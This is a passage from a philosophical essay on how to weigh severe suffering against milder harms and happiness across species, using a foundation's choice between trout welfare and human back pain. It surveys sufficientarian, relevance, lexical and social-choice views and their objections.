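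Crisp then asks what an impartial and compassionate spectator would want. Compassion responds to people who lack something, so it should stop at some threshold. Under his "Compassion Principle", non-trivial benefits to those below the threshold have absolute priority over benefits to those above it. Below the threshold, benefits matter more when they are larger, go to more people, or go to people who are worse off.

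The principle thus gives people below the threshold absolute priority over people above it, but gives the worse off among those below only finite priority. If the threshold is 25, raising one person from 22 to 24 takes precedence over raising any number of people from 26 to 100. Crisp thinks this is less implausible than it looks, because compassion applies only to people below the threshold.

Crisp has more trouble with cases where everybody is below the threshold. One person at level 1 is being tortured, and release would raise her to 20. Several thousand people at 20 have migraines, and relief would raise each of them to 21. He replies that we can give the size of the benefit so much weight that the torture victim comes first. But on his table of weights, her release has a value of 1,729 and relieving each migraine has a value of 81, so relieving 22 migraines would outweigh releasing her.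 Heavier weights would raise that number, but if the values add up, some number of migraines will be enough. A defender of strict priority would draw a line between torture and migraine to prevent this.

Crisp's threshold also causes problems when applied across species. In his example, 1,000 people in considerable pain are at level 6 and would rise to 20 with pain relief. A contented dog is at level 3 and would rise to 4 with better biscuits. With a threshold of 5, the biscuits have absolute priority over the pain relief. The dog is at 3 because the scale measures how good a whole life is for its subject, and on most theories of welfare even a happy dog's life contains less value than most human lives.

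We could avoid this by comparing the dog's life with the lives open to it, as McMahan suggests. By that standard, the dog is not badly off. Crisp is still willing to take the conclusion about the biscuits seriously, and mentions a story that the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart pitied his cat for being a cat. A severity line avoids the problem more directly, because a contented dog is not suffering, whatever its lifetime level of welfare.

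### Having enough

Crisp's principle is a form of *sufficientarianism*, the view that what matters most in distribution is that everyone has enough. Harry Frankfurt defended the idea in 1987 as an alternative to equality. The version Adler and colleagues study first minimises the total shortfall of those below a threshold, usually giving larger shortfalls extra weight. It uses welfare above the threshold only to break ties. The two-step rule has the same structure if "enough" means freedom from severe suffering and the rule applies to moments.

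Sufficientarians need not make the priority absolute. In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji describes the basic idea as giving "at least some priority" to people below the threshold. If each unit of improvement below the threshold counted ten times as much as a unit above it, eleven units above would outweigh one below.

A finite weight also makes decisions less sensitive to errors in measuring welfare. In *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, Cato and Chung (2025) defend continuity in welfare because nobody can measure and compare well-being precisely. This condition requires that if one outcome is better than another, it is also better than any outcome sufficiently similar to the other. It differs from the continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which is about probabilities. Under an absolute threshold, a tiny error about which side of the threshold a trout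 falls on can reverse a decision affecting millions of people. If the weight rises smoothly with severity, the same error changes the trout's claim only slightly, though it could still tip a close decision.

Cato and Chung also discuss two replies from sufficientarians. Ben Davies argues that two outcomes can be almost identical in welfare but differ greatly in something else that matters, such as autonomy. This reply doesn't help much with a rule about how bad an experience is. Lasse Nielsen argues that numerical examples can misrepresent the values behind them. His reply is more promising here, because if agony differs in kind from discomfort, states on either side of the threshold may differ more than their numbers do. A defender would then have to show that this difference in kind exists, and an interval of thresholds might describe it better than a single threshold.

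### Urgency instead of preference

People can also try to rank claims without measuring how strongly anyone feels about them. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) contrasts subjective standards, which rest only on the preferences of the people affected, with objective ones. He thinks subjective standards give very counterintuitive results about which claims are urgent, and that we seem to use objective standards in practice.

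Scanlon's best-known example concerns a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too* (Bruenig, 2013) quotes the passage in order to attack it. In it, Scanlon says that the strength of a stranger's claim on us depends on what the stranger's interest is, and need not be proportional to the importance he attaches to it. The man's claim to help with the monument may be weaker than a claim to help with getting enough to eat, even if both would require the same sacrifice from us.

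Ranking interests by urgency is useful when preferences can't be compared. The foundation can ask what kind of interest is at stake without knowing whether a trout wants to breathe more than a person wants a comfortable back. It might agree that suffocation is a serious harm to any animal that suffers from it, and that a slightly cramped tank is a lesser harm. But it still wouldn't know how suffocation feels to a trout. And because the ranking is only an order, the foundation can't use it to work out how many cramped tanks are as bad as one suffocation.

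Scanlon himself says that the reasons for using objective standards seem inconclusive and possibly circular. They would be circular if, for example, we called food urgent because other people ought to provide it, and then said they ought to provide it because it is urgent. In his later *The moral basis of interpersonal comparisons*, Scanlon (2012) notes two common worries about comparing people's welfare: that such comparisons involve value judgements unsuited to social policy, and that they may be impossible. An objective ranking of interests eases the second worry by relying openly on value judgements, so people who disagree about what is valuable for a trout will produce different rankings.

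### Claims too small to count

Many people think that a large enough number of serious injuries can outweigh a death, but that no number of headaches can. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends a principle, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", that gives both answers. A person's claim to be helped is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is *relevant* if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing against it. Under this principle, we should ignore irrelevant claims and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

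Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for whether a lesser harm is relevant to a greater one. If a man can use his own resources either to save himself from paraplegia or to save a stranger's life, it would be admirable to save the stranger, but he may save himself. We can sympathise with his putting his own claim first, so paraplegia is relevant to death. If he faced only a headache, he would have to save the stranger, so headaches are not relevant to death and no number of them can outweigh a life.

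In an online survey of 532 people, 63.9% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Only 4.1% thought that both could, which is what standard versions of the priority view imply, and 31.2% thought that neither could. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or members of a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve says that people interested in the question were probably overrepresented.

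Unlike a severity line, relevance depends on which harms are being compared. Headaches might count against a sprained ankle, for example, even though they don't count against a death. Milder suffering therefore does more than break ties whenever nothing far worse is at stake.

It also means that adding an option can change the best choice among the others. Suppose that lost fingers are relevant to paraplegia but not to death. We might then prevent a million lost fingers rather than a thousand cases of paraplegia. If it also becomes possible to save one life, the fingers stop counting, and the best choice may become preventing the thousand cases of paraplegia, even though we don't save the life. Patrick Tomlin argues that views of this kind violate plausible consistency requirements, and Mann defends these views against Tomlin in *The relevance view*.

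When feelings can't be compared precisely, a relevance test sometimes lets us avoid counting. If living in a cramped tank is far less bad than agony at every plausible exchange rate, we don't need to know how many fish live in cramped tanks. But Voorhoeve's test depends on how partial someone may be to his own interests, and a trout has no views about what morality permits. We would have to imagine an advocate for the trout and ask how strongly she could press its case. We would also still need a way to add up the strengths of the claims that pass the test.

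Voorhoeve also describes a health-funding proposal that combines a relevance cut-off with a finite weight. It measures a treatment's benefit by the disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) it averts, where DALYs measure healthy life lost to illness or early death. The permitted cost per DALY averted is €80,000 times the annual burden of the condition, on a scale from 0 (no health problem) to 1 (death). A condition with a burden of 0.8 therefore justifies spending up to €64,000 per DALY averted, four times the €16,000 for a condition with a burden of 0.2, so the more severe condition gets greater but still limited priority. The formula requires a common scale of burdens, which the foundation doesn't have for trout and people.

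### When badness rises faster than intensity

Practical lexicality is the view that no amount of mild suffering that could actually occur would outweigh agony. It is the strongest view that still uses finite weights. The philosopher Lars Bergström seems to hold something like it, since he says that "nothing realistic that could happen" could counterbalance the bad.

Vinding suggests that badness rising faster than intensity leads to this view, but that depends on how much faster it rises. Suppose that headaches have an intensity of 2 and the worst agony has an intensity of 10. If badness is the cube of intensity, a headache has a badness of 8 and agony a badness of 1,000, so more than 125 hours of headache outweigh one hour of agony. If instead each step on the scale makes pain ten times worse, the eight steps from 2 to 10 make agony 10<sup>8</sup> times as bad as a headache.

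Neither curve is steep enough for practical lexicality on a cosmic scale. If there could be 10<sup>64</sup> hours of headache, as Bostrom's estimate suggests, then each of the eight steps would have to make pain more than 100 million times worse, since (10<sup>8</sup>)<sup>8</sup> = 10<sup>64</sup>. It's hard to see what evidence could support a factor that large, and if the amount of mild suffering we could affect is infinite, no finite factor is enough. But if agony is 100 million times as bad as headache, a foundation that can prevent at most a few million hours of headache will always do better to prevent an hour of agony, so for its purposes that weight works just like strict priority.

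This reasoning requires a measure of intensity that is separate from badness. A person's ratings rank her pains, but they don't show that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 9 to 10. If we stretched the upper end of the scale, badness could rise in proportion to intensity without making agony any less bad. The important claim is about how many times worse agony is than a headache, and the shape of the curve is only one way of arriving at it.

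The calculation resembles the priority view applied to moments, but the justification is different. On the priority view, relieving agony has extra moral weight beyond the good it does the sufferer. Someone who accepts Vinding's reasoning can leave out that extra weight and give agony priority because it is so bad for the sufferer.

### An example with a finite weight

Suppose one episode of severe suffering counts for 1,000, and a moderate harm in another kind of mind counts for somewhere between 0.01 and 10. Nobody can narrow that range. We can prevent either the severe episode or some number of the moderate harms.

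| Moderate harms | Total if each counts 0.01 | Total if each counts 10 | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 500 | The severe episode |
| 5,000 | 50 | 50,000 | Undecided |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | The moderate harms |

Fewer than 100 moderate harms are less bad than the severe episode at every weight in the range, because even at the highest weight, 10, they total less than the episode's 1,000. More than 100,000 are worse than the episode at every weight, because even at the lowest, 0.01, they total more than 1,000. Between those numbers, the answer depends on the weight. For example, the severe episode is worse than 5,000 moderate harms if each harm counts for less than 0.2.

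Giving severe suffering a larger weight moves the undecided region without making it proportionally narrower. If the severe episode counted for a million, it would outrank fewer than 100,000 moderate harms and lose to more than 100 million. The upper limit would still be 1,000 times the lower one, because each moderate harm could still count for anything from 0.01 to 10. Knowing more precisely how much the moderate harm counts would narrow the region. If we could show that it counts for between 0.1 and 1, the original limits would become 1,000 and 10,000.

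Adding Voorhoeve's relevance test would enlarge the undecided region. Suppose a harm is irrelevant if it is less than a two-hundredth as bad as the severe episode, which here means it counts for less than 5. If each moderate harm counts for 10, more than 100 of them would outweigh the episode, but if each counts for 1, no number would, because each would be irrelevant. The answer would then depend on the exchange rate for every number of moderate harms above 100.

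A finite weight therefore reduces the need for an exchange rate but does not eliminate it. If each of the 20,000 trout suffers severely and so counts for 1,000, the trout total 20 million, while 2,000 people with back pain total at most 20,000 if each counts for no more than 10. The foundation should then buy the stunning equipment at every weight in the range. But an adviser who thinks that trout feel very little would reject the figure of 1,000. And the extra weight makes no difference to the choice between providing roomier tanks and relieving sore backs, because no one in that choice suffers severely.

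## The case for letting happiness count against suffering

Every programme the foundation has considered so far relieves or prevents something bad. But much of what people want for themselves and their children, such as friendship, music and interesting work, would appeal to them even if they had no pain to escape. Opponents of a special rank for suffering think that such goods matter in their own right. Under strict priority, positive welfare counts only when two options tie on severe suffering, which real options hardly ever do. These opponents therefore think the rule neglects most of what makes a life worth having.

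### Trades that benefit everyone

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord first considers the view that only suffering counts. He imagines a utopia, full of joy and free of suffering, that is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving only the pleasures of muzak and potatoes (an example he borrows from Parfit). On this view, there is no reason to prevent the loss. Letting happiness break ties between outcomes with equal suffering would provide a reason, but Ord then supposes that one inhabitant pricks her thumb while smelling a rose. If any suffering outranks any happiness, we should reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes to spare her the prick, even though she thinks the rose was worth it.

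Limiting strict priority to suffering above a certain severity excludes a pinprick but not a kidney stone. If one inhabitant is going to pass a stone, strict priority still favours reducing everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes to prevent it, even though she would lose her happiness too.

Ord's main argument is that all these views can make everyone worse off. People accept some suffering for a benefit when they go to the gym or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time, and on any common theory of well-being such trades can improve their lives. Suppose everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, where a unit measures how much something adds to or takes from a person's own well-being. Each person gains 5 units overall. But if suffering counts ten times as much morally, each trade has a moral value of 10 − 50 = −40, and we ought to stop people from making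 it.

The two-step rule faces this objection only where the suffering is severe, as it is in some cases. A musician who has gone deaf might want a treatment that restores her hearing after ten minutes of agony. She would be glad of it for forty years, and nobody else would suffer. If her deafness never causes her severe suffering, strict priority ranks leaving her deaf above treating her, which is hard to believe. A defender could follow Ryder and let a person's happiness make up for her own suffering, but never for anybody else's. That would allow the treatment, and also a painful operation that gives a dog years of running about. But the priority would then depend on who benefits from the agony as well as on how bad a moment is.

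Practical lexicality avoids Ord's objection if agony takes priority only because it is so bad for the person who suffers it. The objection applies to any extra weight given to suffering beyond how bad it is for that person.

Ord also thinks that other views explain many of the cases that attract people to suffering-focused ethics. Popper contrasted relieving someone's suffering with increasing the happiness of a man who is doing well anyway, but the sufferer is also worse off than that man. To separate suffering from being badly off, Ord asks whether we would rather remove a minor pain from an extremely fortunate person or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who prefers the second is responding at least partly to how badly off people are. A defender of the two-step rule can give the same answer, because the pain is minor. The test would be harder for her if the fortunate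 person had a kidney stone instead of a minor pain.

### Whether good lives are worth creating

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks any adequate moral theory must rank a utopia above an empty void. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, he opposes the view that we have strong reason to prevent miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. His main premise, quoted in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"*, is that it is intrinsically good for "Awesome Lives" to come into existence, meaning lives of very high quality on whatever dimensions matter.

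Chappell grants that we have more reason to prevent bad lives than to create good ones. He thinks any further asymmetry in our duties comes from how burdensome they are. Raising a happy child takes years of a parent's life, while not conceiving a child who would be miserable is usually much less of a burden. If he is right, the difference in duty is not evidence about whether happy lives are good.

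The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar challenge. He thinks any argument that creating a life of suffering is bad would also be a good argument that creating a flourishing one is good. In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Vinding complains that MacAskill does not ask whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones. The complaint seems fair, since a supporter of strict priority can agree with Chappell and MacAskill that good lives have value but deny that this value ever makes up for agony.

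The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?* replies to Chappell that many suffering-focused writers prefer utopia to the void, provided the utopia contains no extreme suffering. The disagreement is therefore about slightly imperfect utopias. Suppose one inhabitant in a billion has a single hour of agony in an otherwise splendid life. Most people who agree with Chappell about the perfect utopia will feel almost as sure that this one is better than the void, but strict priority implies that the void is better.

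The Center answers that total utilitarianism has worse implications. On that theory, filling a void with people in torment would be an improvement, as long as we also created enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Creating hellish lives would also be an improvement if it raised enough people from near-perfect to perfect bliss. These are serious objections to total utilitarianism, but a person can let happiness count against suffering without holding that every small pleasure does so.

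Some writers reject Chappell's premise. On what the Center calls minimalist views, which draw on Buddhist and Epicurean ideas, well-being is the absence of bad things, and much of what we call pleasure is relief from craving or discomfort. A utopia without suffering would then be neither better nor worse than a void. Vinding, in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, also doubts that our lives are as good as we think. He cites a pilot study in which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger had students' phones vibrate at random times and asked whether they would relive the moment just before. On average, they said no 72 percent of the time. Metzinger himself does not treat the result as significant, and it would be weak evidence even with a larger sample, because few people would choose to relive a moment like washing the dishes even if it wasn't bad.

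### The extinction objection

R. N. Smart imagined a ruler who could end all human suffering by painlessly destroying humanity. This case is a problem even for a view that gives priority only to suffering above a severity line, because some people will almost certainly suffer severely if humanity survives. Step one therefore ranks the empty world higher, however happy everyone else would have been. Mogensen considers this the most serious drawback of holding that some suffering cannot be compensated for.

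Ord applies the same reasoning to single deaths. If human lives have negative value on average, as many defenders of negative utilitarianism claim, then other things being equal, it would be good for one's mother to die, and the best health system would be the one that saved the fewest lives. Strict priority leads to the same conclusions if a person will probably have one severe episode in her remaining years, whether or not lives have negative value on average.

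Popper accepted that Smart's conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were a criterion of right action, but said he had never meant it as one. Later writers who want to rank outcomes have had to answer Smart in other ways.

One answer is to put the line very low. Mogensen points out that the level of a tortured life could be so low that we are unsure whether anyone will ever live one. Such a low line is easier to set for whole lives than for moments. Few people are in agony from birth to death, but hospital burns units treat people in agony every week, and a line for moments would have to lie below all of that agony. It would then probably lie below a trout's suffocation too, and the rule would no longer help the foundation choose.

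A second answer is that we cannot decide what to do from a ranking of outcomes alone. Even if an empty world would be better, killing everyone to bring it about would violate their rights. Mogensen also mentions reasons for preserving humanity that do not depend on adding up the value of future lives. Samuel Scheffler argues that many things we value now, such as research that will take generations, would lose much of their point if nobody came after us. Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself, which gives us reason to keep it going but not to create as many happy people as possible.

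This answer explains why the ruler should not use the weapon. It does less to explain why it would be terrible if an asteroid painlessly killed everyone tonight, since an asteroid violates no one's rights. To explain that, a defender has to count something besides suffering when ranking outcomes.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding notes that the claim Mogensen discusses compares extremely bad lives only with happy ones. It leaves open whether death, murder or frustrated preferences might be comparably bad. If they are, the asteroid could make things worse. These harms might be absent if everyone freely decided not to have children, and Vinding suspects that most people would find that kind of extinction far less bad.

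He also gives empirical reasons to doubt that strict priority favours extinction in practice. Humanity might abolish suffering altogether, or reduce it by leaving fewer wild animals. Sentient life could also evolve again after an extinction and suffer for hundreds of millions of years. These possibilities don't help with Smart's hypothetical case if he stipulates that nothing will ever live again. The defender then has to rely on other harms, such as death. But if death can count against severe suffering, the defender has to say how many deaths are as bad as a given amount of agony, and strict priority was supposed to avoid that sort of comparison.

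Other critics, including Knutsson in *Thoughts on Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, argue that the extinction objection applies equally to traditional utilitarianism. That theory would require killing eight billion people with a welfare of 60 each if they could be replaced with eight billion people at 61, because total welfare would rise by eight billion. It would also require killing everyone without replacing them if the future were going to contain more suffering than happiness. According to Vinding, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who argues against negative utilitarianism, acknowledges that many common objections to it have similar counterparts against traditional utilitarianism and therefore do little to decide between the two theories.

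The parallel holds only in part. A utilitarian favours destruction only if something better would replace what is destroyed or if the future would be bad on balance, whereas under strict priority one future episode of agony is enough to make the empty world better. The reply also doesn't affect someone who lets happiness count but isn't a utilitarian. She can believe both that happy lives make the future worth having and that nobody may kill people to replace them with happier ones.

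Crisp asked in a 2021 essay for the *New Statesman* whether extinction would be bad at all, and Vinding suggests that evolution may have biased us towards continued existence almost regardless of the consequences. Evolution presumably also shaped our horror of pain, so this kind of explanation can undermine intuitions on both sides.

### What Omelas shows

In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a locked room. Most citizens learn to accept this, but a few leave for good. Many readers sympathise with the ones who leave, and it is natural to infer that they think no amount of happiness could make up for the child's suffering. Mayerfeld draws this conclusion from the William James case that inspired the story.

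Mogensen thinks the reaction comes instead from the wrong the citizens do to the child. People can refuse to be complicit in that wrong without judging whether the happiness outweighs the misery. Leaving is also a strange way to improve the outcome, since the child goes on suffering. Ord makes a similar point about utopias that depend on forcing innocent people to suffer. Building one would seem wrong even if it contained less suffering than the alternative, so the amount of suffering cannot be the only thing that troubles us.

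Mogensen tests his explanation by removing the exploitation from the case. The child now lives in a far-off country, and the city's happiness does not depend on her, but the effort to rescue her would destroy that happiness. He no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her, though Mayerfeld keeps his own judgement after a similar change.

Vinding objects that Mogensen's revised case introduces a new distraction, because destroying a city may be bad for reasons unrelated to the value of happiness, and people tend to favour whatever already exists. He would rather ask whether to create the beings, starting from a world with nobody in it. He adds that the child's misery, though horrible, is far milder than the worst suffering, so a defender of priority for extreme suffering could set the threshold at something worse than the child's misery.

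Vinding's version seems better, since nobody is exploited and there is no city to destroy. But people may still be reacting to something else, such as the belief that creating someone who will be miserable is wrong, whatever happens to others. The story is therefore weak evidence for strict priority. Mogensen's explanation isn't evidence against strict priority, because even if exploitation accounts for our reaction to Omelas, happiness may still be unable to make up for agony.

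### Goods that small harms cannot outweigh

Mogensen's proof of strict priority relies on the outweighing premise, that adding any group of good lives is no improvement if enough barely bad lives are added with them. A person who wants happiness to count against suffering can reject this premise and hold that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad lives outweighs them.

Lexical total utilitarianism has this result. It represents each life with a pair of numbers, adds the pairs, and ranks the totals by the first number. A defender of strict priority can use the same method, but here the first number measures how a life goes in deep and important ways, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second measures minor goods and harms.

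Let an excellent life be (3, 50), a barely bad life (0, −1), a tortured life (−2, −80) and an empty population (0, 0). One excellent life and a quadrillion barely bad ones add up to about (3, −10<sup>15</sup>), which is better than nothing because 3 is greater than 0. So the outweighing premise is false. One excellent life and one tortured life add up to (1, −30), which is also better than nothing, so torture can be offset. Yet a tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones, because −2 is less than 0. Someone can therefore accept the torture premise, which many people find compelling, without giving up offsetting.

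It may seem odd that the smallest lead in deep goods should outweigh any deficit in minor goods. Jacob Nebel has proposed an ordering on which a large lead always wins, but a small one wins only if the deficit in minor goods is not too great. Suppose that any lead above 1 is large, and that a smaller lead must be more than a hundredth of the deficit to win. A population that leads by 0.5 in deep goods is then better if it trails by 40 in minor goods. If it trails by 1,000, neither population is at least as good as the other, so they are incomparable. This version of lexical total utilitarianism therefore gives up completeness as well.

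The choice between these views matters a great deal for very numerous animals. Mogensen cites estimates of about ten thousand trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish. A trout may produce 20,000 fry and a cod a million or more, almost all of which die before they can breed. A life that consists of little more than a painful death may well not be worth living. But the young fish are so rudimentary and die so soon that they might be barely conscious, in which case their lives may be only slightly bad. If the outweighing premise is true, enough of these lives outweigh all the good human lives, whereas under lexical total utilitarianism no number of them outweighs the best human lives.

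Mogensen tentatively extends this to chickens raised for meat. The agricultural economists F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk concluded that in the United States these chickens have lives worth living on average. Mogensen knows many people who find this very hard to believe, but he expects that if the economists are wrong, they are not too far wrong.

Even if he is right about the average, the two-step rule could give a different answer, because it applies to moments rather than to whole lives. In a study Mogensen cites, 3.3% of birds could barely walk just before slaughter. If the same was true of the nearly 9 billion birds that American farms produced in 2007, about 300 million could barely walk. Some of them may have suffered severely for a time, even if their lives were only barely bad overall. Step one counts that suffering, but it could make little difference in a ranking of lives by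 their overall quality.

How much lexical total utilitarianism neglects animals depends on what goes into the first number. If only autonomy and meaning belong there, a hen can have neither a deep good nor a deep harm, and no amount of agony among hens could outweigh a slight gain in one person's autonomy. If agony counts as a deep harm wherever it occurs, the hen's suffering has the same rank as the best human goods, and the foundation would again need an exchange rate, this time between agony in hens and meaning in people.

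### A being that can feel joy but not agony

Suppose a species of bird can feel great joy but nothing worse than mild disappointment. The foundation can either save a forest where a million of these birds would live in delight for decades, or spare one trout from suffocation. If the trout's suffocation is agony, strict priority favours sparing the trout, because even the greatest joy is a moderate interest and does not count in step one. Strict priority also implies that it would be better for all million birds to die painlessly than for the trout to suffocate.

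Equal consideration of suffering does not protect the birds, because they cannot feel agony. If they could, the rule would give their agony the same weight as a trout's. One can object on their behalf that the rule counts only the kind of welfare they lack.

One reply, suggested by the Center for Reducing Suffering, is that someone who is already happy may have little or no claim to be made happier. This is plausible for birds already living in delight, but less so for birds that have spent their lives in bare cages, feeling almost nothing, when they could have lived in the forest. The caged birds are not suffering, but they are missing nearly everything their lives could contain. A minimalist view implies that they lack nothing that matters, and a good test of whether one accepts the view is whether one can believe this.

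A more modest reply is that the rule is only a guide for cases where nobody can compare moderate interests. If we can tell that the birds' joy matters more than the trout's agony, we should save the forest. We should give priority to the agony only when we can't tell.

In the earlier example, the trout's agony counts for 1,000 and each bird's joy counts for somewhere between 0.01 and 10. A million birds then total at least 10,000, so the foundation should save the forest at every weight in the range. With 5,000 birds, the total lies between 50 and 50,000, which could be less or more than 1,000, so the guide favours the trout. The birds now lose out only when the comparison is in doubt, so they lose much less than under strict priority.

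To get this result, however, the defender must accept that enough joy can outweigh agony. She also needs a reason to favour the trout when the comparison fails. Chappell concedes that preventing bad lives matters more than creating good ones, which gives some support for favouring the trout, but not for deciding every doubtful case against the birds.

The remaining neglect is also greatest for the minds we understand least. Suppose the birds are so unfamiliar that each one's joy might count for anything from 0.0001 to 1,000. A million birds then total between 100 and one billion, so the comparison is in doubt again and the trout comes first. The birds lose the forest only because we know less about them, even though the upper estimate of their joy is now a hundred times higher.

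## How much comparison the rule still needs

Step one still requires the foundation to judge that the trout are below the severity line and the people with back pain are not, but the rule might need far fewer comparisons between minds than other rules do. Economists can determine precisely how much comparison a rule uses by changing the numbers that represent each subject's welfare and checking whether the rule still ranks the outcomes in the same order.

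### With no comparison at all

Suppose we can order each mind's states from worse to better but know nothing about how one mind's states compare with another's. We could then replace the trout's welfare numbers with any others in the same order, leave the person's unchanged, and lose no information. A ranking that uses only what we know should stay the same after this replacement. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call such requirements "information invariance".

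No sensible ranking meets this condition. Suppose a person is at 1 and a trout at 2 in outcome A, and outcome B swaps these levels. An impartial ranking treats A and B as equally good, because they differ only in who gets which level. If the person's 1 and 2 are then changed to 1 and 4, and the trout's 1 and 2 to 2 and 3, A has the person at 1 and the trout at 3, while B has the person at 4 and the trout at 2. The condition requires that A and B still be equally good. By impartiality, B is also exactly as good as an outcome C with the person at 2 and the trout at 4. A and C are therefore equally good, even though the person and the trout are both better off in C.

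This is a small instance of the impossibility theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. In Blackorby and Bossert's version, no complete and transitive ranking can be impartial, place whatever is better for everybody higher, and use no comparisons between subjects. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that measuring each mind's welfare more finely doesn't remove the impossibility. The example shows this, since the person's new numbers are 3*w* − 2 and the trout's are *w* + 1, and changes like these preserve the relative sizes of gains and losses within each mind.

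Arrow's theorem rules out a dictator, meaning a subject whose preferences always settle the ranking, but it doesn't assume full impartiality. Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004), in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments*, remark that in some sense we would need comparisons even to choose a dictator.

### What each rule compares

For each rule, the table below lists changes to the numbers that never affect the rule's ranking. *Leximin* is the rule of helping the worst off first and, if they do equally well either way, the next worst off, and so on. The last two rules assume that all minds share a line, set at zero.

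| Rule | Changes that never affect the ranking | What we must compare |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Multiply everyone's welfare by the same positive number; add any constant to each mind's | Units |
| Leximin | Apply the same increasing function to everyone's welfare | Levels, all the way up |
| Priority view (square-root form) | Multiply everyone's welfare by the same positive number | Levels and units, with a shared zero |
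| Extra weight below a line | Multiply everyone's welfare by the same positive number | Units, and one shared line |
| Headcount rule | Apply any increasing function to each mind's welfare that leaves zero where it is | One shared line |

Total utilitarianism needs the exchange rate that the foundation lacks. It doesn't need level comparisons if the same subjects exist in every outcome, because adding 100 to each trout's welfare then raises every total by the same amount. If the choice affects how many trout exist, the extra 100 per trout would count in favour of creating trout, so we also need to know where zero is on the welfare scale.

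Leximin ignores the size of gains and losses, so it needs no exchange rate between them. But if two options are equally good for the worst off, leximin compares them by how the next worst off fare, and so on up through any further ties. Applying it on a fish farm might therefore require deciding whether a contented trout is better off than a mildly bored person.

The priority view gives a gain of a given size more weight when it goes to someone at a lower level. To apply it, we must be able to compare more than levels and units. Blackorby and Bossert report that if levels and units are all we can compare, a few standard conditions leave only two kinds of ranking for three or more subjects: leximin, and rankings that agree with total utilitarianism whenever the totals differ. The conditions are impartiality, separability, a minimal concern for equality, and the principle that an outcome is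 better if someone gains and nobody loses.

The square-root form of the priority view shows why. In the earlier example, raising one subject from 4 to 9 counted the same as raising another from 64 to 81. Suppose we add 36 to everyone's welfare. The sizes of the gains and the order of the subjects stay the same, but the two gains now add about 0.38 and 0.82, so the rule favors the better-off subject. To rule out such a shift, we have to say what level zero stands for.

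One candidate comes from Sen, who, according to Maskin's *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, allowed that some choices might involve a "distinguished point of utilities below which misery dominates". In *Social Choice with a Poverty Line* (2015), Maskin sets zero at such a line, so we may multiply everyone's welfare by the same number but may not add a constant. He also assumes that as one subject loses more and more, another must gain at an equal or rising rate to make up for it. Given impartiality and a few other standard conditions, the best outcome then has the greatest weighted sum of welfare, in which amounts below the line count at least as much as amounts above it, and possibly many times more.

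That simple form of weighted priority still needs an exchange rate between the welfare of different minds. If amounts below the line count ten times as much, raising a trout from −2 to 0 adds 20, while raising a person from 5 to 20 adds 15. If we halve the trout's numbers and leave the person's alone, the trout's relief adds only 10, so helping the person takes priority.

### The headcount rule

The headcount rule is to choose the outcome with the fewest subjects below the severity line. In the next table, the foundation can either stun one trout or treat one person's back. The last two rows show the same options with the trout's welfare numbers tripled.

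| Option | Trout | Person | Subjects below 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stun the trout | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Treat the back pain | −4 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Stun the trout (tripled) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Treat the back pain (tripled) | −12 | 10 | 1 | −2 |

The total favours treating the back pain with the original numbers and stunning the trout with the new ones, while the headcount favours stunning the trout with both. The headcount also wouldn't change if we replaced the trout's −4 with −0.001 or minus a million, because a negative number stays negative as long as zero doesn't move. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* makes the same point about the share of people below a poverty line, which is the same whatever numbers we assign to an ordered set of categories.

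But we have only assumed that zero means the same thing for the trout and the person. An adviser who thinks that suffocating trout feel very little will want to add 5 to the trout's numbers rather than just shrink the −4. This puts the suffocating trout at 1, above the line, so the headcount is then zero for both options.

The headcount rule therefore helps with only some disagreements about exchange rates. Two advisers who agree that the trout are in agony can apply it even if they disagree about whether a trout's relief is worth ten days without backache or ten thousand. But the foundation's advisers seem to disagree mainly about whether trout feel agony at all, and the rule can't help with that.

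### How far a shared line goes

List (2001), in *A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route*, considers a case where we know only how each subject's states rank and which of them are above a common zero-line. He finds new ways to escape Arrow's theorem, but calls them limited. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, notes that List's result still requires us to compare the sign of certain welfare differences between subjects. In the trout case, this means comparing whether each subject is above or below the line.

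Even with a shared line, the contradiction about outcomes A, B and C still arises if every number in it is above the line, because we can make both changes to the numbers without moving zero. So no complete, transitive and impartial ranking can rely on a shared line alone and always rank what is better for everyone higher. The headcount rule avoids the contradiction by giving up the last condition. For example, it counts no improvement when two contented animals both become blissful.

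We could instead break ties in the headcount by following one chosen subject's preferences. That subject would not be a dictator, since the headcount could override its preferences, but the ranking would hardly be fair.

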